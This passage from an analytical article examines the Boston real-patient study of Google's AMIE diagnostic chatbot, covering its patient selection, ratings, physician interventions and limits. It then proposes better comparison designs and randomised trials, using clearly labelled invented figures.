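The model changed after 50 conversations, but comparing results before and after reveals little about the effect of the change. With about 49 patients in each group, first-choice accuracy would have to differ by around 20 points to be distinguishable from chance. The 56% figure combines results from both systems.

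These results do not rule out that AMIE is better than a PCP, because the study did not compare it with PCPs who were never sent its notes.

### Which patients took part

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and the analysis included 98 patients, about 7% of that number. Eligible patients were adults with a single complaint who were registered at the practice and had English as their main language. They also needed an account on the practice's website and a laptop or desktop computer. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care.

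The participants were fairly young. About half were under 50, while people over 60 made more than half of all urgent visits. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often needed longer chats because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines and past illnesses.

These choices probably made the task easier. They excluded many people who would have had trouble with AMIE, including those with poor English, for whom its accuracy had fallen most in the simulated tests. So patient selection is unlikely to explain why AMIE was less accurate with real patients than with actors. If anything, its accuracy across all the clinic's patients would be lower than 56%.

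Because of the screening, the study also lacked the most important safety test, which is how AMIE handles a real patient who needs emergency care. No patient was sent to emergency care, and the researchers say that this remains unstudied. The Boston study therefore adds almost nothing to the first AMIE study's inconclusive result on escalation.

### What patients thought of the conversations

Patients and reviewing physicians rated four of the same qualities: how well AMIE understood the patient's concerns, how well it addressed them, its empathy, and its care for the patient's welfare. The physicians gave higher ratings than the patients on all four. The patients' ratings were also lower than the ratings actors gave in earlier AMIE studies.

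Real patients and actors differed most clearly on trust. Fewer than half of the real patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half felt that it seemed honest and trustworthy. The researchers suggest that the lower ratings may reflect a basic limitation of simulated studies. That seems right for trust, because the actors had no private information to protect, while the real patients were giving their own medical histories to a research system as a stranger watched the screen.

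Most patients would have been happy to use AMIE again. Their general attitude to AI improved after the chat and was still better after the appointment. But they knew they were being watched, which may have made them more polite in the surveys, and they filled in the first survey just after speaking to the supervising physician.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the physicians' higher ratings. All eight reviewers were among the study's authors. They rated only AMIE's conversations, with no PCP conversations for comparison, so they knew that each one was AMIE's.

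Physicians gave higher ratings than in the researchers' earlier work with actors, but the model and the reviewers had changed as well as the patients. This makes it hard to support the researchers' reading of the increase as a sign that simulated results carry over to the clinic. Real patients also rated AMIE lower than the actors had.

### What the supervising physicians changed

A physician watched every chat and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress. No physician had to stop a chat, though by the rule of three the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. After each chat, the same physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

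The preprint describes three chats in which the physician stepped in with a remark:

- to ask about symptoms that might have meant an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have
- to explain when the patient should seek emergency care
- to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still in the future

Reports on the *Lancet* version give a higher number. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that AMIE hallucinated in one conversation and that clinical information was added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at "as many as six". The two reports are consistent, since the total is five if the hallucination occurred in one of the conversations with added information and six if it occurred in a different one.

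The physicians corrected or added something in about one chat in 20. Two of the three remarks in the preprint were about emergencies. Without the physicians' input, the PCP might have covered the same points at the appointment, or a patient might have waited too long at home. The study can't show which would have happened, because the patients got the missing information straight away. Its safety results therefore apply to AMIE supervised by a physician.

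A PCP still rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because, as Hits Radio reports, AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis and this made the patient anxious. A referee of the first AMIE study had warned that the system might convince people they were seriously ill. Actors could not have shown this harm, because they have no reason to worry about a diagnosis that isn't their own.

The *Lancet* paper states that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, made the same point about supervision and asked for larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care.

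### Testing the same system on actors and patients

The Boston results can't be compared directly with the simulated ones because too much else differed. A study designed to link the two would use the same system version, reviewers and rating forms, and change only whether the patients are real or simulated.

Researchers could base the simulated cases on real patients. Suppose 200 patients chat with the system before an appointment and agree to let researchers use their records. Once the final diagnoses are known, the researchers write a scenario pack for each patient, and an actor uses it to play that patient in a chat with the same version of the system. The pack should draw on the PCP's notes as well as the original chat, because the chat contains only the facts that the system elicited the first time.

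Reviewers would then rate all 400 conversations in random order, without being told which were with actors. Here are invented results for whether the first diagnosis was correct:

| | Right with the patient | Wrong with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the actor | 120 | 40 |
| Wrong with the actor | 10 | 30 |

The system is right in 80% of cases with actors and 65% with patients, a gap of 15 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 22). A developer who later tested a similar system on actors would have some idea of how much lower its score would be with patients.

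The table also shows that the system failed with 70 of the real patients, and that the acted versions revealed 30 of those failures (43%). The other 40 came from something the actors did not reproduce. Researchers would probably learn more about simulation from reading those 40 pairs of transcripts side by side than from any average, because they could see what the real patients did differently from the actors.

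Physicians should take part in both halves of the comparison, with the actors and with the real patients. If the system scored 80% with the actors and 65% with the patients, while physicians scored 70% and 64%, the system's lead would shrink from 10 points to 1. A clinic choosing between the system and physicians needs to know that, and can't work it out from the system's scores alone.

Researchers could also borrow the Dutch method and send actors unannounced into a working service. The system would run with its everyday settings and delays, and the staff who are supposed to catch its mistakes would be doing their normal work. An actor could describe a heart attack, which no study could ask a real patient to do, and the researchers could see how long it took for someone to tell the actor to call an ambulance.

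### A randomised trial with outcomes

None of these designs shows whether patients end up healthier. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to usual care or to care with the system, and follow both groups.

Three groups would be better than two. The first group would get usual care. In the second, patients would talk to the system, but the PCP would see the transcript only if it contained something urgent. In the third, the PCP would always get the transcript. Comparing the first two groups would show how the conversation affects patients, and comparing the last two would show how the transcript affects PCPs. The second group would also largely solve the problem with the reference standard, because most of its PCPs would diagnose patients without seeing the system's list.

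The main outcomes should be events that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation, such as emergency admissions, serious diagnoses missed at the first visit, and complications from tests. The researchers should look for missed diagnoses equally hard in every group. If the system leads to more scans, the group using it will have more diagnoses on record even if its patients are no sicker.

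Such a trial has to be large. The table shows roughly how many patients it would need in total, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in harm.

| Rate with usual care | Rate with the system | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 13,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 47,000 |

The Boston clinic completed 100 chats in about eight months. At that pace, one clinic would need about 90 years to enrol 13,500 patients. A trial that size would have to run in many clinics at once and let people use their phones, and physicians could hardly watch every chat. The researchers would therefore need good evidence from smaller supervised studies before starting it.

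The Boston researchers cite earlier work in which having patients give their history to a language model before seeing a specialist made the consultations more efficient. Microsoft plans a hospital study of MAI-DxO. Efficiency is much easier to measure than harm, because every consultation can be timed but serious harm is rare. The first trials will therefore probably show whether these systems save time long before they show whether they are safe.
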